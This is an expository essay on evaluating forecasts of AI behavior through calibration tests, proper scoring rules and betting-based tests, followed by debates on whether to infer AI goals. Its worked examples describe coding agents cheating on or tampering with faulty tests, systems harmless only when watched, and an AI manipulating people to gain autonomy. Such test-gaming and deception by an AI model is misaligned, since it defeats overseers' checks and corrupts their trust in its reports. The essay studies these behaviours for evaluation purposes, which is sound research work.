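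Suppose an evaluator gives a probability of 0.02 to misbehavior in each of 200 sessions with an AI system, and the system misbehaves in 9 of them. She expected 4, so the numerator is 5. The denominator is √(200 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 1.98, so Z is about 2.5. If her forecasts were right, the probability of a Z at least this high would be about 0.6 percent, using the standard normal distribution.

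A significance level like that usually depends on the whole probability distribution behind the forecasts, including what the forecaster would have said after records that never occurred. Under Dawid and Vovk's strong prequential principle, the interpretation of a test should not depend on that distribution. Z satisfies this principle at least approximately, because if the forecasts are right and the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) is large, Z closely follows the standard normal curve under almost any distribution. Dawid and Vovk suggest waiting until that sum exceeds some large number before running the test.

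In the example, the sum is only 3.9, so the normal table gives only a rough approximation. If the evaluator would have forecast 0.02 for every session regardless of earlier outcomes, the exact probability of nine or more misbehaviors under her forecasts is about 2 percent. Her forecasts still look too low, but less clearly than Z suggests. This problem will often arise with misbehavior that a developer hopes is rare, because the sum becomes large only after thousands of sessions.

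A forecaster can also be well calibrated overall and still miss an obvious pattern. If a system cheats on every odd-numbered task and no others, a forecaster who uses the rule of succession will still expect about the right total over 1,000 tasks. Dawid therefore also checks calibration on selected parts of the record. The checker may select tasks by any rule, as long as she decides whether to include each task before seeing its outcome. Otherwise she could pick only the tasks on which the system cheated and make any forecaster look wrong. In this example, the forecaster gave a probability of 1/2 for each of the 500 odd-numbered tasks and the system cheated on all of them, so Z for those tasks is about 22.

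Dawid also proved that two sets of forecasts must converge if a computer could generate both and both stay calibrated under every selection rule a computer could apply. Evaluators with different theories of what a system wants would therefore end up making the same forecasts for the sequence they both observe, if their forecasts met these conditions.

### Scoring one forecaster against another

Dawid compares forecasters by adding up their penalties, and a lower total is better. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is −log of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If she gave misbehavior a probability of 0.02 and the system misbehaved, her penalty is −log 0.02, or about 3.9 (with natural logarithms). If it behaved harmlessly, her penalty is −log 0.98, or about 0.02.

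Over 200 sessions with 9 misbehaviors, the evaluator who always said 0.02 pays:

9 × 3.912 + 191 × 0.0202 ≈ 39.07

A rival who said 0.04 throughout pays more for each harmless session and less for each misbehavior:

9 × 3.219 + 191 × 0.0408 ≈ 36.77

The rival wins by 2.30. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so each total is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the whole record. The record was therefore e^2.30, or about 10, times as probable under the rival's forecasts. Statisticians call this number a likelihood ratio and normally use it to compare two hypotheses about how the data arose. Dawid points out that it can also compare how well two forecasters did, even if neither hypothesis is true.

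The same holds for a Bayesian who averages over many hypotheses. Her forecasts, one session at a time, multiply out to the average probability that her hypotheses gave the whole record, weighted by her prior:

total score = −log ∫ p(record | θ) π(θ) dθ

Here *θ* is the parameter and *π* is her prior for it. The integral is the marginal likelihood, and the ratio of two marginal likelihoods is a Bayes factor, the standard Bayesian measure of how strongly data favor one model over another. Comparing two models' logarithmic scores is therefore equivalent to computing the Bayes factor between them.

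The table gives the scores for four forecasting systems on the same 200 sessions. One starts with equal probabilities on 0.02 and 0.04 and updates by Bayes' rule, and another uses the rule of succession.

| Forecasting system | Total logarithmic score | Probability of the record, relative to "always 0.02" |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.02 | 39.07 | 1 |
| Always 0.04 | 36.77 | 10.0 |
| Equal prior on 0.02 and 0.04 | 37.36 | 5.5 |
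| Rule of succession | 40.00 | 0.39 |

The evaluator who hedged between two rates finished only 0.6 behind the better one, and the gap could never have exceeded log 2, or 0.69. The rule of succession came last, even though it ends near the observed rate of 4.5 percent, because it starts by giving misbehavior a probability of 1/2, which worsened its score in the early sessions. It lost to forecasts that were too low, so a comparison can identify the better of two forecasters without showing that either is good.

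A forecaster who uses the observed rate as her forecast would do far worse, because she would give misbehavior a probability of zero until it first happened and then receive an infinite penalty.

This way of scoring also penalizes overfitting, which means fitting a model so closely to old data that it forecasts new data badly. Each forecast is made before its outcome is known, so an overfitted model scores worse. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* compares the method with cross-validation, in which a researcher repeatedly sets part of the data aside and predicts it from the rest. In Dawid's method, the forecaster predicts each outcome exactly once and never uses later outcomes to predict earlier ones.

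If an evaluator's odds on one goal hypothesis over another rise tenfold, the Bayes factor is ten, which means the first hypothesis assigned the record ten times the probability the second did. This interpretation holds even if all the hypotheses are false.

### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

Two years before he named the prequential approach, Dawid proved a theorem that made him doubt part of de Finetti's theory. The theorem, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), concerns a coherent forecaster who makes a forecast each day and gets feedback after each one. She chooses some of the days to check, deciding on each before she knows its outcome. If she keeps choosing days forever, she must be certain that the proportion of those days on which the event happens will approach her average forecast for them.

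The proof treats the forecaster's errors as a gambler's winnings. Each day, the outcome minus her forecast has an expected value of zero under her own probabilities, given what she knows that morning. From her point of view, she is therefore playing a fair game for small stakes, and the average winnings per round in such a game shrink to zero in the long run.

The theorem leaves a coherent forecaster unable to learn from a bad record. Suppose that every day she states a temperature and thinks tomorrow's maximum is equally likely to be above or below it. After many days, 80 percent of the maximums have been above her figure. By her own probabilities, each day was an independent toss of a fair coin, so this record was almost impossible. But she is still committed to a probability of 1/2 that tomorrow's maximum will be above her figure.

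If it rains on only 20 percent of the days when the forecaster says 30 percent, Dawid shows that she can't coherently correct for this by reading her 30 as 20. She already knew about her past errors when she arrived at 30 percent, so she would be giving two probabilities to the same event on the same information.

Dawid found it hard to accept that a coherent forecaster must give zero probability to being poorly calibrated, since most real forecasters are poorly calibrated to some degree. He wanted a theory of rational belief to include some form of "Cromwell's rule", Lindley's name for the advice not to give zero probability to anything that could happen. He concluded that a person should treat her own probabilities as tentatively as she would treat the output of a medical diagnosis program, and replace them when they fail. He admitted that replacing them is incoherent and not guaranteed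 to improve her forecasts.

Joseph Kadane, a statistician who commented on the paper when it appeared, did not dispute the theorem but thought Dawid read too much into it. To have the probabilities the theorem assumes, a person would have to anticipate every future observation and scientific discovery and decide beforehand how to respond to each. If she had done that, Kadane did not think it unreasonable for her to expect calibration in the infinitely distant future. He also noted that no finite run of failures contradicts a claim about an infinite sequence.

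A coherent forecaster would escape the problem if her probabilities kept her calibrated on every possible sequence. Dawid doubted that such a forecaster could exist, and Oakes (1985) proved that none can in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*. For any forecaster, Oakes describes a world where the real chance of rain depends on her forecast and always differs from it. For example, the chance might be 80 percent whenever she forecasts 30 percent. She will be miscalibrated in that world no matter how she learns.

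The statistician Mark Schervish replied that failures of this kind are not rare. He proved that every forecasting system is miscalibrated on uncountably many of the sequences it might face, as Belot recounts in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013). Dawid answered that any Bayesian whose forecasts a computer could generate would still give those sequences a total probability of zero. Belot then argued that the sequences are typical in a mathematical sense that doesn't depend on anyone's probabilities. In his example, two players take turns adding stretches of any length to an endless record of snowy and snowless days. One tries to make the forecaster calibrated and the other tries to prevent it, and the second player can always win. In Belot's view, Bayesian rationality requires people to be certain that they will be calibrated, even though they typically won't be.

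These arguments are less worrying for people who evaluate forecasts in practice. Belot says that practical statisticians face no special problem, since they have little concern with calibration over an infinite sequence. The forecaster fails in these arguments because outcomes depend on her forecasts, but real weather doesn't. An AI system's behavior might, if the system could read or guess what its evaluators expected and had some reason to do something else.

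Conversely, *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) notes that a forecaster can have a well-calibrated record even if its forecasts don't come from a single coherent probability distribution.

### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster can get around Oakes's argument by choosing her forecasts partly at random. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that she can then make her stated probabilities match the observed frequencies as closely as she likes, whatever sequence she faces. This makes calibration look less valuable, because she can achieve it without knowing anything about the weather or the AI system.

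The forecaster must keep her random choices secret until she announces them. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, describe her usual opponent as seeing everything she does except the result of her random draw. They also prove that, in general, her calibration error cannot shrink faster than one over the square root of the number of forecasts, so she needs at least four times as many forecasts to halve it.

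One procedure of this kind uses ten bins, from 0–10 percent up to 90–100 percent. According to *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, psychologists measure calibration with the same ten bins. Before each event, the forecaster forecasts the midpoint of a bin whose record is accurate so far, counting an unused bin as accurate. If there is no such bin, events must have happened too often in the lowest bin and too rarely in the highest, since a frequency can't be below zero or above 100 percent. There must then be two neighboring bins where events have happened too often in the lower one and too rarely in the upper one.

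She picks one of those two bins at random. If the event happens, it improves the upper bin's record or worsens the lower bin's, depending on which she picked. If it doesn't happen, the effects reverse. An opponent who can't tell which bin she will pick can't reliably make her record worse. If she sets the odds of picking each bin to suit the sizes of the two errors, her overall error shrinks until the frequency of events in each bin roughly matches that bin's forecast.

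A calibrated record doesn't show that a forecaster knows anything about what she is forecasting. Checking parts of the record doesn't fully solve this, because mathematicians have shown that a forecaster without such knowledge can also guarantee calibration on many subsets chosen in advance.

Forecasts can also be calibrated and nearly useless even when the forecaster uses no trick. Foster and Hart (2023) imagine a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100 percent and 0 percent and is always right, while another says 50 percent every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first helps people decide when to carry an umbrella.

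### How proper scoring rules reward informative forecasts

Foster and Hart distinguish the two forecasters with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. The score is the sum of two parts. The first is calibration error, which is zero for both forecasters. The second measures how much outcomes vary among days that received the same forecast. It is zero for the forecaster who alternates and 0.25 for the one who always says 50 percent. To get a low score, a forecaster has to be calibrated and also give different forecasts to days with different outcomes.

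The Brier and logarithmic scores are both proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster expects to do best by stating her actual probabilities. For the Brier score, a little algebra shows why. If her actual probability is *q* and she states *p*, her expected penalty is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

She can't change *q*(1 − *q*), and she makes the rest as small as possible by setting *p* equal to *q*.

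Some reasonable-looking scoring rules reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. One such rule penalizes a forecaster by the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the AI misbehaves and 0 if it doesn't. An evaluator who believes the probability of misbehavior is 0.02 expects a penalty of about 0.039 if she reports 0.02, but only 0.02 if she reports zero. She therefore does best by reporting that misbehavior never happens, even though she believes it occasionally does.

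Suppose an AI system works through 1,000 coding sessions, and in 200 of them the tests are faulty and can't be passed honestly. The system cheats in 40 of those 200 sessions and in 8 of the other 800. A forecaster who gives cheating a probability of 0.048 every time is perfectly calibrated, since the system cheats in 48 of the 1,000 sessions. A second forecaster, who says 0.20 when the tests are faulty and 0.01 when they are not, is also perfectly calibrated. But her Brier score is better, at 0.040 against 0.046. Her total logarithmic score is also better by about 48, which means she gave the whole record more than a billion billion times the probability that the first forecaster did.

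Dawid and Vovk also let an evaluator score forecasts by the decisions they lead to. Suppose a human review of a session costs 1 unit and each unreviewed cheat costs 20. A developer should pay for a review whenever the probability of cheating exceeds 0.05. Someone who relies on the constant forecast of 0.048 will never order a review, and the 48 cheats will cost 960 units. Someone who relies on the colleague's forecasts will review the 200 sessions with faulty tests and miss 8 cheats elsewhere, for a total cost of 360 units.

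### Testing by betting

Glenn Shafer, who developed a game-based theory of probability with Vovk, uses bets to test whether somebody's probabilities are any good, whereas de Finetti used them to say what a probability means. *Improving Data Analysis by Testing by Betting* (Shafer, 2023) describes a game with three players. Forecaster announces probabilities, Skeptic bets against them at the prices they imply, and Reality announces the outcome. Skeptic starts with one dollar and may never borrow. The more money Skeptic ends up with, the stronger the evidence against Forecaster.

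In the example of the 200 sessions, Forecaster says 0.02 each time. Skeptic suspects that the rate is closer to 0.04, so before each session she divides all her money, putting 4 percent on misbehavior and 96 percent on harmless behavior. A ticket on misbehavior costs two cents and pays a dollar, so a misbehavior doubles her money. After a harmless session she has 0.96/0.98 of what she had before, a loss of about 2 percent. With 9 misbehaviors and 191 harmless sessions, she finishes with:

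2⁹ × (0.96/0.98)¹⁹¹ ≈ 9.97 dollars

This is the same likelihood ratio of about 10. Dawid and Vovk show that the link between Skeptic's money and likelihood ratios is general. Any strategy that never risks debt multiplies Skeptic's money at each step by the probability some rival forecast gave the actual outcome, divided by the probability Forecaster gave it.

If Forecaster's probabilities are right, every bet is fair, and Skeptic has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever turning her dollar into ten. On Shafer's scale, doing so is therefore about as strong evidence against Forecaster as the occurrence of an event specified in advance and given a probability of 0.1. This is weaker evidence than the calibration test's exact probability of 2 percent. Even if Skeptic had known there would be nine misbehaviors and picked the best constant rate, 0.045, she would have ended with only $10.62. The evidence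 against the forecast of 0.02 is suggestive, and more sessions would help.

With an ordinary significance test, it matters why the evaluator ran those extra sessions. Shafer recalls that Joseph Rhine's laboratory, which studied extrasensory perception, stopped testing each subject once the subject's success rate looked significant. If an evaluator recalculates Z after each session and stops when it passes 2, Z will usually pass 2 eventually, even if the forecasts are perfect. Skeptic can look at the results and then decide to continue, because her bets are fair by Forecaster's own numbers whenever she makes them.

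Suppose she bets on 300 more sessions the same way. If 12 of them show misbehavior, her ten dollars grow to about 108, which would be strong evidence against the forecasts. If only 4 do, her money falls to about 36 cents. Under Shafer's rules, she can't claim the ten dollars she once had, since she chose to keep betting. If she runs several tests against the same forecaster, she has to report the combined result, not only the bets she won.

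This kind of testing suits an AI system in use, because sessions keep arriving and nobody fixes their number beforehand. The forecasts don't have to come from a probability model, and Shafer mentions neural networks and meteorologists' physical models as other sources. *Anytime valid and asymptotically optimal inference driven by predictive recursion* (2023) turns the idea into a general test of statistical models. The test divides the probability a flexible forecasting system assigned to the data by a summary of the forecasts from the model under test, and it rejects the model only if the flexible system has forecast significantly better.

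Dawid told Shafer and Vovk that he was as confused about the prequential principle as when he introduced it, and that hardly anyone but them had taken it very seriously. He thought it was at its best in the betting game, where no statistical model underlies the forecasts, so a critic can only compare them with outcomes. He described the rest as "excess baggage".

Still, Skeptic needs an idea about what Forecaster has missed. If a system cheats on every second task and Forecaster always gives a 50% chance of cheating, Skeptic wouldn't get rich by betting on a higher or lower overall rate, but she could nearly double her money on every task if she noticed the alternation. So if Skeptic fails to get rich, the forecasts may be good, or she may not have thought of the right bet. Someone who believes that an AI system is pursuing a particular goal can use that belief to choose her bets, and her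 winnings will measure how much the belief improved on Forecaster's probabilities.

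## What is the case for dropping the question of what an AI system wants?

Dawid's approach lets an evaluator use hypotheses about an AI system's goals as long as they improve her forecasts. Some researchers would leave goals out altogether. Four arguments support this position, concerning what people can check, what a posterior means when every hypothesis is false, how many objectives fit the same behavior, and what a developer needs to know before releasing a system. None of these arguments requires that AI systems have no goals.

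### People can score forecasts

A forecast of what an AI system will do is easier to test than a claim about what it wants. If an evaluator gives a probability of 0.03 to cheating on each coding task, her colleagues can score her forecasts after enough tasks and compare her score with anyone else's. If she claims instead that the system wants to pass tests by any means, it is much less clear what would prove her wrong. When the system passes up an easy chance to cheat, she could abandon her claim, or she could add that the system suspected someone was watching. A claim about goals leads to a prediction only when she combines it with assumptions about what the system believes and how well it plans, and she can often adjust those assumptions afterward.

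The argument also depends on the premise that people who release powerful systems should base their decisions on claims with a track record that others can inspect. If so, evaluators should publish forecasts rather than conclusions about goals. On this view, Anthropic's moderate confidence that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals would be a weak basis for a decision, because nobody can count how often such statements turn out to be true.

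A defender of goal hypotheses can answer that scientists accept many claims they check only indirectly. An evaluator could fix her extra assumptions in advance and score the forecasts that follow from them. A more serious worry is that checks on predictions can miss the most important difference, which is whether a model is reliable or compromised. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) presents a proof that two such models can match on every prediction-based check, including accuracy and calibration, and still behave very differently in use. The paper concludes that finding the difference requires access to the model's decision mechanism.

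The theorem is about models that make predictions themselves, such as which patients are getting worse, but an AI system that is harmless only during tests raises the same problem. The theorem gives evaluators a reason to look inside a system, but not to guess its goals from its test results, since someone who does that has no more information than a forecaster with the same results.

### A score keeps its meaning when every hypothesis is false

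Suppose an evaluator considers three hypotheses about a coding agent: it wants to finish tasks, to please users, or to get high marks from graders. But training has given the agent a large collection of habits that don't fit any of them. After 500 tasks, her posterior probability for "high marks" is 0.97, even though all three hypotheses are false.

The evaluator's forecasts can still be checked against what the agent does. Suppose her total logarithmic penalty over the 500 tasks is 60, while a colleague who used only the past frequency of cheating has a penalty of 55. This comparison is valid whatever produced the agent's behavior, and it shows that she would have done better to copy her colleague. On this argument, evaluators who expect all their goal hypotheses to be false should try to improve their forecasting scores instead of trying to become more certain about which hypothesis is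 true.

The weakness of this approach is that forecasters can be scored only on past tasks. To pick a forecaster for a new kind of task, the evaluator has to assume that whoever did better on the old tasks will do better on the new ones, and that assumption may be false too. A false hypothesis can also lead to good forecasts. Hardly any company cares only about profit, but someone who assumes that one does can still predict that it will raise prices when its costs go up. Similarly, a rough hypothesis about an AI system's goals might lead to better forecasts in a new situation than exact frequencies from an old one.

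### Many objectives fit the same behavior

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer chooses a reward function, which assigns points to what a system does, and trains the system to earn as many as it can. In the inverse problem, an observer watches a system act and tries to work out the reward function. Consider two candidates for a coding agent:

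- Reward 1: one point for each bug fixed
- Reward 2: one point for each test passed

If the tests pass exactly when the bugs are fixed, the same behavior is best under both rewards, so an observer can't tell the rewards apart no matter how long she watches. The best behavior differs when a test is faulty, because Reward 2 then favors tampering with the test.

Other differences between rewards never affect the best behavior. Take any reward *R* and add two terms:

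R′ = R + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here Φ assigns a number to every state the agent can be in, and the discount factor γ sets how much less a point is worth if it comes one step later. With γ equal to 1, for example, the agent might gain five points whenever it opens a log file and lose five whenever it closes the file. Over a whole task, the added terms cancel step by step, and if Φ is zero when the task ends, only −Φ(starting state) remains. The agent can't influence that term, so the same behavior is best under *R* and *R′*. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) builds on a 1999 proof that such changes always preserve the best behavior, and describes every change that preserves it in a given task.

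Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) write in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that an observer can't identify the reward even with perfect information about optimal behavior. Researchers often add assumptions until only one reward fits the data, but their answer then depends on those assumptions. By this argument, an evaluator who names a system's objective is reporting her assumptions at least as much as her observations.

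Cao and colleagues also offer the best reply to this argument, though it is only partial. They assume that the agent usually picks better actions but sometimes picks worse ones, so the frequencies of its choices show how strongly it prefers one to another. In a simple version with a single choice, each action's probability is proportional to e raised to its reward. An agent that repairs a bug honestly 90 percent of the time and cheats the other 10 percent then values the honest repair more by log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 points. In longer tasks, the observer can't tell whether the agent values an action for itself or for what it leads to. But she can recover the reward up to a constant if she sees the agent pursue it in sufficiently different environments. For the coding agent, those environments would need to include tasks with faulty tests.

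This method works only if the agent's reward stays the same across environments and the observer is right about how the agent turns rewards into choices. The observer also has to watch the agent in situations where the candidate rewards predict different choices. If the predictions differ only about what the agent would do once nobody could stop it, she can't safely run the experiment.

However, an observer may not need to identify a single reward function. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that all the plausible rewards might lead to the same outcome in a given application. Bellot and colleagues apply a similar idea to an agent's beliefs. They call a system weakly predictable in a new situation if an observer can rule out at least one decision because it is worse than some alternative under every internal model that fits the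 data. If that decision is the unsafe one, the observer has a safety guarantee without knowing which model is right. The guarantee depends on treating the system as an agent with a goal. So underdetermination is a good reason not to settle on one objective, but an evaluator can still reason about a set of possible objectives.

### What a release decision depends on

A developer deciding whether to release a system wants to know the expected loss:

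expected loss of release = Σ_b L(b) × p(b | data, release)

Here *b* is a way the system might behave after release, and *L(b)* is the loss from that behavior. The formula doesn't include goals. An evaluator can use hypotheses about goals to work out the probability of each behavior, but once the developer has those probabilities, learning which goals the evaluator had in mind would not change the decision.

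Return to hypotheses A (harmless everywhere) and B (harmless only during tests), with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Suppose the chance of serious harm after release is 0.001 under A and 0.5 under B, and the harm would cost 1,000 units. The expected loss is:

1,000 × (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 50.9

A colleague who never thinks about goals and gives serious harm a probability of 0.0509 gets the same expected loss. If the two agree about the benefits of release, they should make the same decision.

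The source of the colleague's 0.0509 is less clear. Someone who assigned a probability of 0.1 to A and 0.9 to B would expect a loss of 450.1, even though all three people could make identical forecasts for every test. The argument shows that goals matter to the decision only through behavior, but it does not show that anyone can forecast behavior after release without thinking about goals. A developer may also have other options, such as retraining the system, and she may need to know what causes the behavior in order to forecast what retraining would do.

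### Probable or predictive

Many arguments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe start from the claim that a system will have an objective, and then infer what the system will do in situations unlike any it has encountered before. In 2023, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that such an argument can justify confidence only if its notion of "objective" is both probable and predictive. A notion is probable if people have good reason to expect that future systems will have objectives in that sense. It is predictive if knowing a system's objective would let people forecast its behavior in situations about as unfamiliar as those that would arise if an AI system carried out a plan leading to a catastrophe.

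Shah thought that no available notion of an objective was both useful for predicting behavior and demonstrably applicable to future AI systems. His basic reason was that researchers don't understand deep learning well enough to forecast how future systems will behave in novel situations. If they could show that these systems will have objectives that predict their behavior, they could already make such forecasts.

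He supported this by reviewing the main definitions. Structural definitions treat something in the training process or inside the system as what drives its behavior. Behavioral definitions derive an objective from what the system does.

| Definition of a system's objective | Probable? | Predictive? |
|---|---|---|
| Structural: the reward function used in training | Yes | No |
| Structural: an explicit measure that a search process inside the system uses to rate outcomes | No | Yes |
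| Structural: whatever goal the system's internal processes loosely optimize for | Yes | No |
| Behavioral: any function that the system's behavior maximizes in every possible situation | Yes | No |
| Behavioral: a simple function that the system's behavior maximizes in every possible situation | No | Yes |
| Behavioral: a function that explains the system's behavior in training | Yes | No |

Every system trained by reinforcement learning has a reward function, but in unfamiliar settings current systems usually break, and some competently pursue something other than the reward. An explicit internal measure of outcomes would be much more informative, because an observer who knew it could work out which outcomes the system would aim for. Shah saw no strong reason to expect neural networks to contain one. He expected many systems to do something that loosely resembles optimizing for a goal,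 but an observer can't forecast much from that description.

The behavioral definitions have a similar problem. For any system, an observer can write a function that gives one point for whatever the system does and zero for anything else. The system maximizes that function perfectly, but knowing this doesn't help predict what it will do. Knowing that a system maximizes a simple function, such as the number of paperclips in the world, would help a great deal, but Shah knew of no strong argument that deep learning systems must maximize one.

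An objective that explains behavior in training is easier to find. We can reasonably say that AlphaZero, a game-playing program, has the objective of winning at Go, because its moves tend to win. That description is reliable for games like the ones people have watched, but many other objectives fit those games equally well and imply different behavior elsewhere, as the two rewards for the coding agent do.

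Even if training favors simple solutions, the simplest objective may not be the right one. Shah gave the example of an agent trained on mazes without loops, which several simple programs could solve. Following the left-hand wall works as reliably in those mazes as planning a route, but it can fail in a maze with loops.

Shah also looked at ways to forecast behavior in novel situations without mentioning objectives, and found the arguments plausible but inconclusive. One argument is that capable systems must have clear concepts that keep working in unfamiliar settings. On this basis, Shah expected GPT-3, an early large language model, to keep producing text with good spelling and grammar in most novel situations. But a system with a clear concept of manipulation could use it to protect someone from propaganda or to talk that person into giving the system more autonomy.

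Shah concluded that arguments from objectives are strong enough to justify work on AI safety, but too weak to justify confidence that disaster will follow without it. His dilemma is less of a problem for an evaluator who only wants a probability. Suppose she thinks a system has a 10 percent chance of having an explicit internal objective, and that such an objective would have a 50 percent chance of leading to serious harm. This possibility adds five percentage points to her forecast of harm, even though she thinks the system probably has no such objective.

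### A forecast with a reason

Shah preferred not to say that an AI system has an objective. He suggested saying instead that the system tended to do X in training and will probably do Z in situation Y, because of reason R. For example, an evaluator might write that a coding agent reported faulty tests whenever reviewers read its work. She might add that she expects it to cheat on about 5 percent of faulty tests when nobody reads its work, because its training rewarded passing tests and penalized only the cheating that reviewers noticed.

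R has to explain why the behavior in Y will resemble the behavior in training or differ from it, so this takes more than extending an old record. Under Dawid's prequential principle, the evaluator's grade depends only on her forecast and the outcome, so R would not affect it. But when nobody has observed Y, there is no outcome yet, and R is all that her colleagues can examine. R may also bring back some of what Shah wanted to avoid, since "because it has learned to care about passing tests" would fit the form. Even then, his proposal would require the evaluator to say what she expects the system to do in Y.

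Shah allowed that researchers could instead look for a better notion of "objective" that is both probable and predictive. He also supported building AI systems that are always trying to do what people want. He used "trying" to describe what developers should aim for, and made no strong claims about how far they would succeed. His advice against talking about objectives therefore reflects what researchers knew in 2023, and he did not claim that AI systems can't have them.

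### Would the same argument rule out human goals?

In the discussion that followed, one critic pointed out that Shah's reasoning seems to apply to people too. Nobody can state a person's objective precisely enough to predict what she will do in every new situation, but it would be absurd to stop talking about human goals, because they often help people predict each other's behavior.

Shah accepted part of the comparison. If someone argued that each human pursues an objective and will therefore seek power and try to wipe out everyone else, he would reject the argument for the same reason. He agreed that giving up talk of human goals is probably bad advice, but saw two differences between the cases. When people say that Alice is trying to advance her career, listeners understand that she also cares about other things, while arguments about AI often need a much stronger notion of a goal. People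 can also predict how others will act from long experience of other people and from knowing their own minds, but they had neither advantage with AI systems.

The critic then asked about aliens who had landed the day before, or octopuses that a cult had spent a century breeding for intelligence. Shah said he would avoid talking about goals in those cases too, at least until people had experience with those creatures. If the creatures had done X so far, he might predict that they would keep doing X. He admitted that this was close to saying they have the goal of X, but he would be much less sure of it than the critic seemed to be.

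Shah's reply depends heavily on how little experience people have with AI systems, and he expected them to gain much more. As evaluators learn which descriptions of a system's goals have led to good forecasts, they will have the kind of evidence that supports ordinary talk about Alice and her career. But that evidence would mostly come from familiar situations, and Shah's argument was about novel ones.

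### Predicting results without a theory of motives

Shah advised against talking about goals, and the researchers behind a program called Predictable AI mostly do without it. In *Predictable artificial intelligence*, Zhou, Casares and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should care less about how well a system does on average and more about whether people can tell in advance where it will do well. They imagine six self-driving systems with the same average success rate, 62.5 percent. One fails mainly on winding roads and another mainly in fog, so a passenger who knows the route and the weather can avoid the failures. Two others fail in patterns that neither the route nor the weather explains, which makes them harder to use safely.

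What the program forecasts is validity, meaning any measurable outcome people care about, such as whether the passenger arrives safely. Zhou and colleagues write expected validity as an average over task instances *i*, systems *s* and users *u*:

expected validity = average over (i, s, u) of ∫ v × p(v | i, s, u) dv

The inner part of the formula is the expected validity *v* for a particular task, system and user. The formula, like the one for expected loss, has no term for goals. Zhou and colleagues also don't try to forecast every action. A passenger doesn't need to know when the car will brake, and people often use AI because they want results they could not have foreseen.

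To estimate *p(v | i, s, u)*, they recommend an assessor, a model trained to forecast another system's results. *Training on the Test Set* (Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed, 2022) introduced the idea and proposed that every AI system in use should have its own assessor. A developer collects a record of past tasks, describes each by features such as its length or whether its tests are faulty, and trains the assessor to estimate the probability of each result. The assessor can be as simple as logistic regression, according to *Beyond the high score* (2025). The assessor then forecasts the result of each new task before the system starts, and the developer can refuse tasks where the forecast risk is too high. A company could use this to reject prompts likely to make a chatbot break its safety rules.

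Zhou and colleagues grade assessors with proper scoring rules, such as the Brier and logarithmic scores. They define a system's unpredictability as the lowest expected penalty that any forecaster in a chosen family can achieve. If a system succeeds on 70 percent of tasks at random, the best forecast is 0.7 every time, with an expected Brier penalty of 0.21. Predictability is separate from quality, since a system that sends every customer complaint to the wrong department is perfectly predictable.

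The program's supporters don't argue against goals. They list alignment among the things that better prediction would help with, and they set their work apart from attempts to model a system's internal mechanism. More recently, some of them have brought hidden quantities back in. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, measure propensities, or systematic tendencies in behavior, such as a tendency to avoid risk. They treat each one as a latent variable *θ* and model the probability of success on a task as:

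P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − b_l)) × σ(a(b_u − θ))

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from zero to one. The numbers *b_l* and *b_u* are the lowest and highest levels of the tendency that suit the task, *a* sets how sharply success falls outside that range, and *A* scales the curve so that it peaks at one. Suppose a system can take $10 for certain, a 50 percent chance of $30, or a 1 percent chance of $500. The 50 percent chance of $30 is worth the most on average, at $15. A very cautious system will take the $10 and a reckless one will gamble on the $500, so success requires a level of caution in between.

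Romero-Alvarado and colleagues report that propensities estimated on one set of tasks predicted behavior on others, and that forecasts based on propensities and capabilities together beat forecasts based on either alone. They deliberately pushed the models toward one extreme or the other, so the results are weaker evidence about tendencies models have without such pressure.

In October 2026, Romero, Li and colleagues released test questions for 28 propensities in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*. They find "propensity" a less loaded term than "alignment", but their list includes a need for power, described as a tendency to seek personal impact or control, which comes close to a hypothesis about the system's goals. To check the questions, they had a language model judge which levels of a propensity would lead to the right answer. Its judgment matched the intended range exactly for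 30.5 percent of the questions and came within one level at both ends for 83.2 percent. This check did not measure the need for power in any AI system.

### Intentions defined by behavior

In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) keep words such as "intention", which Shah would avoid, but define them by behavior. They call their view behaviorist, after the tradition in psychology and philosophy that describes minds through what people do. They define a character trait as a score that an observer computes from a model's inputs and outputs, such as the percentage of questions it answers truthfully. The less this score varies from sample to sample, the more consistently the model has the trait.

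They define intention with a comparison. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that he is having a heart attack, and it tells him to call an ambulance. The researchers then change the message so that an ambulance is already on its way. If the chatbot now gives different advice, such as to take an aspirin, it intended to get him to call an ambulance. If it repeats its advice, it didn't. An evaluator can state a probability for each answer beforehand and score those probabilities afterward, so a claim about intention in this sense amounts to a pair of forecasts.

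Ward and colleagues tested language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral with multiple-choice questions of this kind. The largest models scored almost perfectly for helpful and harmless intentions. Another set of questions offered unethical ways to reach a goal, such as spreading rumors about a boss to get the boss's job. To show an unethical intention, a model had to choose to spread rumors when the boss's job was the only suitable one, but not otherwise. None of the models did this consistently. Some of Meta's Llama models often chose the unethical option in both cases, so they showed no intention under the definition even though their behavior was arguably worse.

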